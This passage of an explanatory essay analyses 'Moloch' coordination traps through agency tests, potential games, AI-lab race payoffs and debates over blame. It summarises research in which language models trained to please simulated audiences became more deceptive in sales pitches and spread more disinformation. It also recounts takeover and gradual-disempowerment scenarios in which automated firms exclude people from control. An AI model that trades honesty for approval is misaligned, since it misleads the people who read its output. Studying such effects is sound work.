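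Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right and a 10 percent chance of being on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and let it learn this over repeated trials, heading left becomes the better choice and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, they can break the link between where it ends up and whether it gets any cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

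We can try this on the lake by treating the number of disconnected filters as the action of one suspect, Moloch, and varying d, the monthly damage in dollars that one farm's waste does to each farm. An owner who disconnects gains 300 − d dollars a month, and the thousand owners together gain 300 − 1,000d from that disconnection.

| Damage to each farm | Gain to the owner who disconnects | Gain to all owners together | Filters |
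|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $299.90 | $200 | off |
| $1 | $299 | −$700 | off |
| $301 | −$1 | −$300,700 | on |

This experiment identifies the owners as the agents, because whether the filters run depends only on what each owner gains. If there were a Moloch who wanted dirty water, he should want it most when d is $301 and waste does the most harm, but that is when every filter comes on. If a guardian spirit were looking after the owners as a group, it would have switched the filters on once d passed 30 cents.

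Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. A modeller who left out the owners and kept only the number of disconnected filters and the potential, now (300 − d) × n, might conclude that the lake was one agent pursuing the potential. Their method already makes a similar mistake in a game where a human and a robot share the same payoff, assigning all the decisions to a single agent. But they advise modellers to use only variables that someone could measure and change, and whose values don't constrain each other. The lake's potential doesn't qualify, because nobody can change it without changing what the owners earn.

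Natural selection does better on the test than the lake. If the Arctic lost its snow for good and brown bears caught more seals than white ones, the bears would become brown. Kenton and colleagues handle such cases by asking whether to count the process that made a system as part of it. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it keeps working the same way after someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By the same reasoning, a population of bears together with the selection that shaped it seems to qualify, although it adapts only after many white bears have failed to catch enough food.

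*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition but also requires an agent to have a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. Selection has no model of how coat colour affects a bear. Each owner on the lake has a model of one farm's accounts, but the lake as a whole has no model of its own.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Experiments like these aren't always possible. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make do with watching. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description lists the system's response to each input, while an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever serves it best. Both kinds start with even odds, so Bayes's rule gives

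P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed moves, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

The test compared device and agent descriptions of a yellow triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one. Because the blue balloon was so hard to reach, the odds also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to get there, though 36 would have been enough. When the triangle followed the walls, a simple rule for turning at them predicted its path much better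 than the goal of avoiding them, although it looked at first as if it had that goal.

Somebody who had watched the lake for years while filters cost $300 could not choose between "the lake wants dirty water" and "owners turn off a filter when it costs them more than it saves", because both predict that the filters will be off. Now suppose the inventor's 50-cent filters arrive, and each description has a 5 percent chance of being wrong in any month. Each month the filters are on multiplies the odds in favour of the owners' rule by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so after three such months the odds are 6,859 to one. All of this evidence comes from after the price changed. Both descriptions fit a trap that nobody has disturbed equally well, which may be why it is hard to argue people out of the idea of Moloch.

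Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on what a system has done would count their rock as an agent, since it has blocked the pipe perfectly so far. They add that the comparison fails when a system has very few options, such as a filter that is either on or off, because a description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

### Every behaviour fits some goal

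We can describe a trap as if it wanted something, and defenders of Moloch sometimes claim no more than that, but we can describe a brick the same way. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist looks for a world that the system might believe it is in, and an event that would count as success there. If no other behaviour would give a better chance of success in that world, the theorist may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the technical treatment.

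McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. If success is guaranteed whatever the system does, no behaviour is better than any other, so the brick is doing as well as it can.

Most systems can be described with many combinations of goals and beliefs, because different goals can explain the same behavior when paired with different beliefs. A thousand disconnected filters are consistent with a Moloch who wants dirty water and knows that filters clean it, or with one who wants clean water and mistakenly believes that the filters are making it dirty.

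A stronger reading would make the system's actual behaviour the *only* best choice. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible only for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same history in the same way. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies may be playing well, but for any goal and beliefs that make tossing the coin optimal, some fixed plan would do just as well. So the goal can't explain why the player tosses it. McGregor and colleagues allow an exception for systems with limited memory, for which acting at random can be strictly better than any fixed plan.

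Another of their results is that the theorist can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes's rule after each observation, as long as the theorist also has the system assume that it has not succeeded yet. In their framework success has to happen only once, so the next move matters only if it hasn't happened. A Moloch described this way would always assume it had not yet succeeded, and would keep fouling the lake however dirty it already was.

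### Leaving the god out

The alternative is to describe the process and leave out the goal. Andrew Critch, who studies existential risk from AI, does this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A RAAP is any process that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. For example, if something distracts one member of a group walking to a restaurant, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. The lake example also fits. Any owner could have been the first to disconnect a filter, not just Steve. If someone forced him to run his for a month, the other 999 would stay off, and he would disconnect his again as soon as he could.

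The diners want to reach the restaurant, though, whereas the owners don't want a dirty lake. Critch's term "robust agent-agnostic process" covers both cases, and he says that not all such processes are bad, so the term doesn't distinguish traps from other processes.

Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Companies hand over their management to software because those that don't are left behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch then retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of losing the companies' business. Every version ends the same way, but he wrote them all, so the matching endings illustrate his idea but aren't evidence for it. In the lake example, we can check that the order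 in which filters are turned off makes no difference, because the potential depends only on how many are off.

Critch gives two explanations of how people die out in the story. In the first, many agents each contributed and none was mainly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control. He thinks both are correct, as chemistry and biology can both be correct about the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving each agent stronger preferences against harming people, and the second suggests making the competition less intense. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, comments as tkgilbert that the second kind of explanation refers more to roles and market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, than to particular firms. The lake example supports his point, because replacing Steve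 with a nicer owner would keep one filter running, while merging the farms into three companies would keep them all running.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this sort of description to a whole civilisation. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. About 60 percent of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, so firms have to hire people and sell them things they want. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. This requires only "individuals and institutions following their local incentives", not a plan by any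 human or machine.

That phrase is very plain structural language, but the mechanism it describes may still not work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. Readers can easily miss this assumption when an account describes only incentives, because it has no character whose abilities they might question.

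### One claim, rewritten

In Alexander's essay, Moloch offers people power in return for what they love most. The lake example can be described without Moloch. An owner who stops running the filter earns $299 a month more, whatever the others do. Once more than 700 owners have stopped, those still filtering lose money every month and are the first to go bankrupt. When everyone has stopped, each owner earns $700 a month less than when everyone filtered.

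This version can be tested, which is a great advantage. Anyone with access to the accounts can check the $299 figure and see whether the careful owners start losing money at about the predicted point. It also shows that the owners end with no more "power" than they had at the beginning. And nobody will waste time trying to get better terms, because it contains no offer and nobody who could improve one.

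The rewriting also loses a good deal. Alexander's sentence applies to the arms race and the rats as well as the lake, and someone who remembers it might recognise a new case ten years later. Nobody will do that by remembering $299. (The sentence also seems to apply to the two neighbours and their rule, but there it's wrong, because neither would gain anything by obeying if the other stopped.) The plain version also doesn't sound like a disaster, because "An owner earns $299 a month more" sounds like good news.

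Many writers use "pressure" as a middle option. In a potential game, it can be defined exactly as how much P would rise if one player moved. Every owner who still runs a filter is under $299 of pressure to stop. In matching pennies, one of the players is always under 2 points of pressure to switch, but the switches go round in a cycle. So firms, voters and governments can all be under pressure without heading for the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues do argue for a common direction. For example, companies that grow rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them automate more. That argument is a much better reason to expect a common direction than the word "pressure" is, though it can fail in a country where lobbying doesn't work.

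Writers tend to describe these processes with verbs that suggest an agent, even when they are trying not to. Critch advises readers at the start of his post not to treat his processes as agents, but much later he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, as long as both eventually do. He puts "care" in quotation marks, but the sentence still makes the pressure sound like someone who is indifferent to the order and insists on the result. He could have said that firms gain by automating either job, so they will probably automate both.

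Kulveit and colleagues write that states might end up "optimizing for their own persistence and power". This could mean that officials do whatever keeps them in their jobs, or that a ruler refuses to leave. It could also mean that states which neglect their power lose wars to states that don't. Term limits might help against the ruler, but they would do nothing about the wars.

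## Does the name fit AI? Competing models and racing laboratories

Critch and Kulveit describe the effects of AI on society without naming a god, but Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University called their 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to win over an audience and found that most of them also became less honest. Other writers see Moloch, or at least a prisoner's dilemma, in the competition among the companies that build such models. In both cases, we can check whether the name fits by looking at the payoffs.

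### Training a model to please a crowd

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions, campaign speeches for congressional candidates from their biographies, and social media posts about news articles. In all three tasks, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source text.

The model wrote two texts about each product, candidate or article, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them and gave reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20, working from short biographies. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the texts that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both texts. Each trained model then competed against the original model on 1,024 new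 items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for misbehaviour.

El and Zou report that sales rose 6.3 percent with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9 percent with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5 percent with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are points above an even match, so the 6.3 percent rise in sales means that a trained Llama won 56.3 percent of its contests against the untrained one. The increases in misbehaviour are relative to starting rates that were mostly low.

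Only the two social media figures come from the same model trained in the same way. The 6.3 percent gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased its misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent increase in misrepresentation came from Llama after text feedback. The 4.9 percent gain also came from Llama, but the 22.3 percent increase in misbehaviour came from Qwen. The table below shows each model's gains alongside its own misbehaviour, all after text feedback.

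| Task and model | Contests won | Misbehaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is very weak. GPT-4o checked each set of 1,024 pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so the whole 14 percent increase comes from one check out of three. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable. Flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49, and the three checks nearly agreed. Llama's posts, by contrast, won more likes with less disinformation.

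The measures are also narrower than their names suggest. "Disinformation" means the text contains a number that isn't in the source, such as a death toll of 80 when the article gave "at least 78". A false claim without a number doesn't count. "Populism" means charged phrases like "take back", which GPT-4o found in 27 percent of Qwen's speeches before any training and 30 percent afterwards.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19 and 18 percent respectively. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So training on an audience's preferences can make a model less honest, but how much depends on the model, the audience and what the researchers measure.

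### Who is worse off?

The models probably traded less honesty for success than the word "bargain" suggests. In the sales task, the trained Llama won about 61 more contests per 1,024 than it would have in an even match, but GPT-4o flagged only three or four more pitches. On social media, even if all 32 of Qwen's extra flagged posts would otherwise have lost, they would explain only 32 of its 77 or so extra wins. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal, most of the advantage came from something else, perhaps livelier writing.

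The advantage seems real. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 choices.

Alexander's multipolar trap also requires the competitors to end up worse off but in about the same relative position as before. Suppose two sellers have 50 customers each, and one trains a model and gets 56. If the other does the same, they should be level again. El and Zou found some evidence for this when they matched Llama's two trained versions against each other in the sales task, and the versions split the contests 50.5 to 49.5. But then each seller has 50 customers, as before, and has lost nothing. The harm falls on the customers, who read slightly less honest pitches, so the sellers have no reason to want a way out.

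A modest cost would turn it into a trap. If training a model costs each seller the profit from two customers, a seller who trains alone ends up with the profit from 54 customers and the rival with the profit from 44. If both train, each ends up with 48. Each seller does better by training whatever the rival does, but when both train they have less than the 50 they started with, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Lawsuits or customers who stopped believing any pitch could have the same effect. El and Zou didn't measure such costs. Their experiment shows models learning to please an audience, and the trap is a plausible guess about how sellers would use those models.

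The training didn't need a rival, since the same model wrote both versions that the audience compared. A monopolist testing two of its own advertisements could get the same result. The simulated shoppers couldn't check a pitch against the product, much as Alexander's coffee drinkers can't taste the pesticide. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims because they can look things up. If so, better-informed buyers would help without any agreement among sellers.

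### Three games that look like a race

The companies building the models do have rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls their situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any company that slows alone may lose. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that the prisoner's dilemma is the right game and compares three games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

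In each game, two players decide whether to build something. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1. If only one player builds and both survive, the builder takes 10 from the other. If building causes a disaster, both players lose 10, even if only one of them built. The games differ only in how likely the disaster is. The numbers below are one player's average payoffs.

| This player | The other player | Arms race (no risk) | Assurance game (50% risk) | Suicide race (100% risk) |
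|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Waits | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Waits | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is worth 9 more than waiting, whatever the other player does, but both players would prefer that neither built. In the assurance game, each player does best by copying the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, as does the norm that two neighbours hate but obey. In the suicide race, building is a mistake whatever the other player does, because a player who builds loses 11, while a player who waits loses either nothing or 10.

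If p is the chance of disaster, building against someone who waits yields 9 − 20p, which is better than the 0 from also waiting only when p is below 45 percent. Building against another builder yields −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from waiting only when p is below 90 percent. With these stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 45 percent, an assurance game between 45 and 90 percent, and a suicide race above 90 percent.

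Nobody should take those percentages as estimates. Grace made up the stakes, and she points out that human extinction would cost rather more than ten times a research budget. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general cut-off. Let W be the gain from winning the race and D the loss in a disaster. If we ignore the cost of building, the prisoner's dilemma ends and the assurance game begins when the risk reaches

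W / (W + D)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if the disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

This formula doesn't include the harm of losing to a rival, which people who favour racing usually stress. However large that harm is, it therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but a larger harm does mean that each player needs to be more confident the other will wait. In Grace's version with a 50 percent risk, a player should wait only if they are more than 80 percent sure that the other will. If the harm of losing were 20 instead of 10, they would have to be more than 90 percent sure.

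### What would stop the players from building?

In the arms race, a penalty of more than 9 for building would deter players from building. Reassuring each player that the other will wait would not, because a player who is certain of that still gains 9 by building.

In the assurance game, the players will wait without the threat of a penalty if inspections or other evidence make each more than 80 percent sure that the other is waiting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Neither side gains by cheating once both trust that the other is complying, so the difficulty is in verifying compliance.

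If players in a suicide race know the risk, they will choose not to build, even without penalties or inspectors. Grace compares building in such a race to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because they know it would be bad for them. Anyone who does build has misjudged the odds, so the remedy is evidence about them.

Someone who calls all three games "Moloch" will probably ask for an enforcer. That is the right answer for the arms race, but it is slow and expensive for the assurance game, and it doesn't fit the suicide race, where players build because they are mistaken rather than tempted. The name could also do harm in the assurance game. A player who hears that competition always wins may conclude that the other player is bound to build, and building is the better response to a player who builds. In the arms race, that belief changes nothing because the player would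 have built anyway.

Grace also gives an example in which racing is a mistake even though the risk is much lower. An unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player faces a rival who is putting everything into speed, and half of the player's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The player has no chance of winning by working only on safety and a 50 percent chance by ignoring it. Working only on safety is still the best choice in Grace's spreadsheet, because a win by a rival who is halfway to safe is better than the player's own win with no safety. Grace doesn't think much of the spreadsheet as a forecast, and the result depends on the rival actually using the safety work. But the example undermines the assumption that a player whose rival is racing must race too.

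*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. In its analogy, several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a bigger one. An observer can see that the cities are racing, but whether they should race depends on what is inside the horses.

### How many companies are racing?

In Grace's simple tables, the risk is fixed in advance. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, objects to that way of thinking about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that builders can change the risk by how they build.

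*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

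In the model, each firm expects to benefit if AGI arrives, unless the market has more than a critical number of firms. Above that number, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an account from her university (UChicago Harris, 2026). A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Grace's assurance game has the same feature once both players are building. Each expects to lose 6, but a player who stopped alone would expect to lose 10.

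A crowded market in this model is the closest match to Alexander's trap, and merging firms helps here as it did on the lake. But unilateral restraint has a different effect. When one fish farmer runs a filter, each of the other 999 still gains $299 by disconnecting theirs. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and every firm may come out ahead. Anyone who assumes restraint is pointless because "Moloch" punishes it would miss that option.

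Limits on computing power could make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the industry. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, they also make it safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety, but above that size they make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues don't estimate the critical size for the real industry in their summary of the results, so anyone who wants to tax computing power still has to find out whether the industry is above or below it. They also find that a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

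### The race with China

Many American officials say that the United States can't slow down because China won't. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reply that this race has no finish line, and that the leader's discoveries leak, so when the leader speeds up, the follower does too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

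If they are right, the prize in Grace's game should be smaller. Suppose a lone builder can take only 2 from its rival before the rival catches up, and the other stakes stay the same. The payoff for building alone is then 1 − 12p. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only up to a risk of about 8 percent, instead of 45 percent, and above that they are in an assurance game.

Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders' advantage rests on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. They also concede that self-improving AI might extend a lead indefinitely, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. That exception became harder to set aside in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to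 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Arbel and Tokson also think that talk of a race helps to create one and gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. Each country takes the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It sets out the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, which do form a prisoner's dilemma, and then disputes those payoffs.

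There is historical evidence that countries can forgo an advantage without a treaty. Grace points to human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which almost no country pursues although either might make a country more competitive. She suspects that people treat the economic incentives for AI as "omnipotent" when they are only large. Cloning is an imperfect comparison because any advantage would take a generation to appear, whereas an AI company can sell a new model the day it is ready. Still, anyone who thinks competition overrides every scruple has to explain why almost no country pursues cloning.

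### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Axios later put the number above 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Establishing common knowledge is a good reason to sign if the companies are in an assurance game, but in an arms race they could all know that everyone wants to slow down and still keep building.

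The heads of the companies followed on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours.

These statements reveal less about the game than they seem to, because a player who intends to build still wants the other to wait. If the other waits, the builder's payoff rises from −1 to 9 in the arms race and from −6 to −1 in the assurance game. So a company could sincerely urge everyone to slow down and still intend to go as fast as it can. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules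 that favour the companies that helped write them.

The sacrifices companies make are better evidence. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Outside evaluators are a suitable remedy for an assurance game because they could let each company check on the others. But giving them access doesn't slow a laboratory down, so a company in an arms race could do it too.

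Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. His proposals for agreements with China start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The hardest of his proposals is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. A table with only "wait" and "build" leaves out that choice.

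The White House rejected an AI slowdown. A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

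Bessent and Trump both want to keep going, but their reasons fit different games. Bessent's reason, though he may have others, fits an assurance game because it would disappear if the United States could see that China had stopped. Trump's reason is that the prize is large and the danger small. Reliable inspections of Chinese data centres would therefore address Bessent's reason but not Trump's.

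### What if the builders don't want to stop?

The developers may share Trump's reason. A coordination failure requires an available alternative that everyone involved would prefer. If the developers think AI is worth the risk, no such alternative exists for them, and they aren't in a trap.

Grace's tables leave this out because her builders can only take things from each other. Suppose AI also creates new wealth and cures, worth 5 to each player if anyone builds and there is no disaster. With a 10 percent risk, two builders can each expect

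−1 − (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 5) = 2.5

This is more than the 0 they would get if both waited, so neither would sign a treaty to stop. Game theorists call such a game a deadlock. If the true risk were 50 percent, the players would each lose 3.5 on average. Building would still be better for each of them whatever the other did, so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they wouldn't know it until someone changed their minds about the risk.

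Plenty of evidence suggests that the prize attracts people. Amodei begins his September essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, focuses more on the money, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for one person, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks so might accept a risk that would appal a government planning for the next century.

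Low estimates of the risk are a poorer explanation, at least inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more for an AI takeover. By the formula above, people who put the risk at 10 percent should be in an assurance game if they think disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If they think the ratio is lower, a 10 percent risk won't stop them from racing.

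Much of the behaviour that people cite as proof of a trap has another possible explanation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the closing of safety teams at major laboratories as a sign that companies undervalue waiting because they fear coming second. But a company that simply thought the danger was small would close its safety team too. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see what a company did after its rivals had verifiably slowed down. A company in an assurance game would slow down as well, while one in an arms race would keep building to get ahead. A company in a deadlock would also keep building, but it would already have rejected an agreement for everyone to slow down.

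The tables also cover only the builders. Everyone else shares the risk and may get much less of the prize, so the public could reasonably want a halt that both builders would refuse. Inspections wouldn't help then, because neither builder would stop even if it knew the other had. Legal liability might help if it made the builders pay for the risks they impose on other people. But no court could collect after an extinction, so liability would have to apply before the disaster.

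## Blame: a new villain or an excuse for real people

Some critics think the name Moloch just adds another villain and leaves readers looking for somebody to defeat, while others think it excuses people who could have acted differently. A company that would sign a treaty to stop may have a real excuse for carrying on in the meantime, and people who blame Moloch are more or less accepting that excuse. But a company that would refuse such a treaty isn't in a trap, so it can't use one as an excuse.

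### A god of missing technology

Richard Ngo makes the first complaint in *Meditations on Mot*. Carl tells his friend Allen that a Canaanite god whose name begins with M is responsible for almost all human suffering. Allen guesses Moloch, but Carl means Mot, the god of death and drought. Carl uses Mot to stand for all the technology people don't have, and blames him for diseases that nobody can cure yet, cities without skyscrapers several miles high, and streets without bioengineered trees to light them.

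Allen finds it odd to blame the god Mot for missing technology. He says nothing is holding technology back. People start out without it, and getting it is hard work. Where regulators do stifle research, Carl could blame overregulation and leave Mot out. Carl agrees with all of this, then asks why the same objections don't apply to Moloch, the god of missing coordination.

Allen answers that some coordination failures are so blatant that people naturally suspect an enemy. Carl says that missing technology can be just as blatant, since people carried loads for thousands of years before anyone built a wheel, and the Romans had toy steam engines but never scaled them up. Allen then suggests that Moloch is also a state of mind, which people "channel" when they only pretend to cooperate. Carl replies that people who ridicule anyone trying something new are channelling Mot.

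Allen's last argument is that people could coordinate if they wanted to enough, whereas nobody can conjure up technology. Carl thinks Allen has this backwards and calls "we could just agree" an appeal to magic. He says people have been conjuring up technology for several centuries, but find it extremely hard to make governments more competent or strangers more trusting.

Carl also compares the steam engine with the limited liability company, which lets people invest in a business without risking everything they own if it fails. He thinks the two inventions contributed about equally to spreading prosperity. Hardly anyone would blame Mot for the heavy labour that steam engines ended, so Carl sees no reason to blame Moloch for the problems of trust that limited liability solved.

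Allen then argues that the name at least stops people from blaming each other. Carl answers by distinguishing conflict theory, which treats social problems as fights against opponents, from mistake theory, which treats them as hard problems that people get wrong. He considers blaming a few immoral defectors pure conflict theory, and blaming Moloch only halfway to mistake theory, because it still gives people an enemy to kill. He would rather treat discord as normal and agreement as something people have to invent. He also distrusts the moral tone of "cooperate" and "defect", because fascist and communist leaders came to power by praising cooperation.

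Allen objects that people need an enemy to get them fired up. Carl accepts Moloch as a rallying cry, but not "as a causal node", meaning a reason the world is one way and not another.

### Is Moloch only an absence?

The comparison with Mot fits some traps much better than others. If every village suddenly had a wheel, none would gain by smashing it, so the villages would keep them. If every owner on Alexander's lake suddenly had a filter running, each would gain $299 a month by disconnecting it, and the water would soon be dirty again. The fish farmers lack an agreement, but they also have a payoff that undoes the better outcome whenever they reach it. That payoff is a cause in the ordinary sense, because changing it changes what happens to the lake.

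Self-enforcing norms are closer to Mot. If two neighbours who both hate a rule stopped obeying it together, they would stay free of it. They lack only an occasion to stop, much as a village might lack a wheel.

One of Ngo's readers accused Carl of changing the meaning of "technology" halfway through. At first he means things like wheels and vaccines, but later he includes what the reader calls social technologies, such as markets, constitutions and voting systems. His claim that people are good at technology and bad at coordination only makes sense if social technologies don't count as technology.

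The same reader accepts that coordination failures are failures of technology in the broad sense, but thinks they deserve separate attention because they are often "upstream" of the others. How people coordinate affects what they choose to build. Another reader mentioned roads and wheels, which are of little use without each other, so somebody has to arrange both.

Technology also affects how much people need to coordinate and how well they can. A cheap enough filter would clean up the lake without any agreement, and a satellite that can count missile silos lets countries sign treaties that neither side would have risked before. If coordination is upstream of technology, that is a good reason to look at how people coordinate before blaming the engineers, but it doesn't make lack of coordination the only cause of the problems downstream.

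Someone else suggested splitting Mot into smaller gods and killing them one at a time. Sopona, a West African god of smallpox, is already basically dead. The suggestion is partly a joke, but Mot and Moloch are both too broad to fight as single enemies. Doctors could eradicate smallpox because it was one disease with one vaccine, but nobody could have eradicated "lack of technology" that way. Moloch needs splitting up too, because his traps need different remedies.

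A defender of Alexander said that he writes for a wide audience and that replacing very false beliefs with somewhat false ones is about the most a writer can expect. This seems right for a reader who would otherwise have blamed the cod fishery's collapse on greedy fishermen. A reader who already understood why no fisherman could afford to hold back benefits less.

### Distrust can be personal too

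Joe Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism", which roughly means refusing to trust nature as well as to believe in God. A LessWrong reader objected that trust and distrust are both social emotions, so someone who distrusts nature still treats it as a person. By this argument, deep atheism is closer to religion than ordinary atheism is, because it keeps the relationship but replaces trust with distrust. The reader thought a more thorough atheist would stop personifying nature, and then governments, corporations, ideas and AI.

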